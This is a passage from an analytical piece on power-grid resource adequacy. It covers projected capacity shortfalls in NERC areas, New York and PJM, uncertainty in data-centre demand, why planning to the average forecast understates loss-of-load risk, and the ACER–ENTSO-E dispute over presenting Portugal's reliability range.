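Thirteen of NERC's 23 assessment areas face elevated or high risk within five years, according to Power Magazine. Areas at high risk miss either their regulator's reserve target or criteria that roughly match one day in ten years. Local studies also point to shortages:

| Area | Finding |
|---|---|
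| New York | About 225 MW short from 2033, rising to 1,850 MW by 2036 |
| PJM | 6,831 MW below the reliability requirement in the capacity auction for 2028/29 |
| PJM, worst case in a study for Pennsylvania's regulator | More than 13 days a year with a shortage, against a standard of 0.1 |

The New York figures come from Walton (2026), in *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*, the auction result from EconoTimes (2026), and the worst case from DiGangi (2026), in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*.

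Some of this demand may never appear. Grid Strategies' *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply* responds to NERC by calling for more realistic forecasts of data centre growth. In *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth*, Wilden (2026) reports that the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking connection in Texas to lack matching generation by 2030. A data centre that can't connect causes no shortage, so planners can't treat future demand and future supply as independent either.

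Planning for the average demand forecast understates the risk. Suppose data centres will add either 2 or 6 GW, with equal probability, and LOLE would be 0.02 days a year with 2 GW, 0.1 with 4 GW and 0.9 with 6 GW. The average case of 4 GW just meets the standard, but the expected LOLE is 0.46. As in the newsvendor example, where the wind farm's owner lost money by committing the mean, the average is a poor guide because an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other. Few planners have a sound basis for probabilities like these, so showing the two cases separately is more honest than averaging them.

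European planners recently disagreed about how to present such uncertainty. For 2028, ENTSO-E gave Portugal a LOLE of 1 to 6 hours a year, a range that includes the national standard of 1.46. The range came from two assumptions about how cautious investors are, which affects how many plants they build. ACER's *Decision No 06/2026* (2026) removed the upper figures because a finding of inadequate supply has legal consequences under EU law, and a range leaves it unclear whether they apply. ACER also objected to the method behind the upper figures. Regulators from six countries, including Germany, France and Spain, wanted to keep them as a sensitivity test. A single number may be legally necessary, but it does not show that whether Portugal meets its standard can depend on an assumption about investors.

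Data centres have too short a history for a proper backtest of ten-year forecasts. Planners can still check the components of a forecast: what share of proposed projects get built, how late they open, and how much of their requested capacity they use at the system's peak. They also need to know how errors combine across regions. If a developer applies in two regions for one project, at most one region's forecast will be right, and adding the two together counts the project twice. If demand for computing falls short of expectations everywhere, every region's forecast will be too high.
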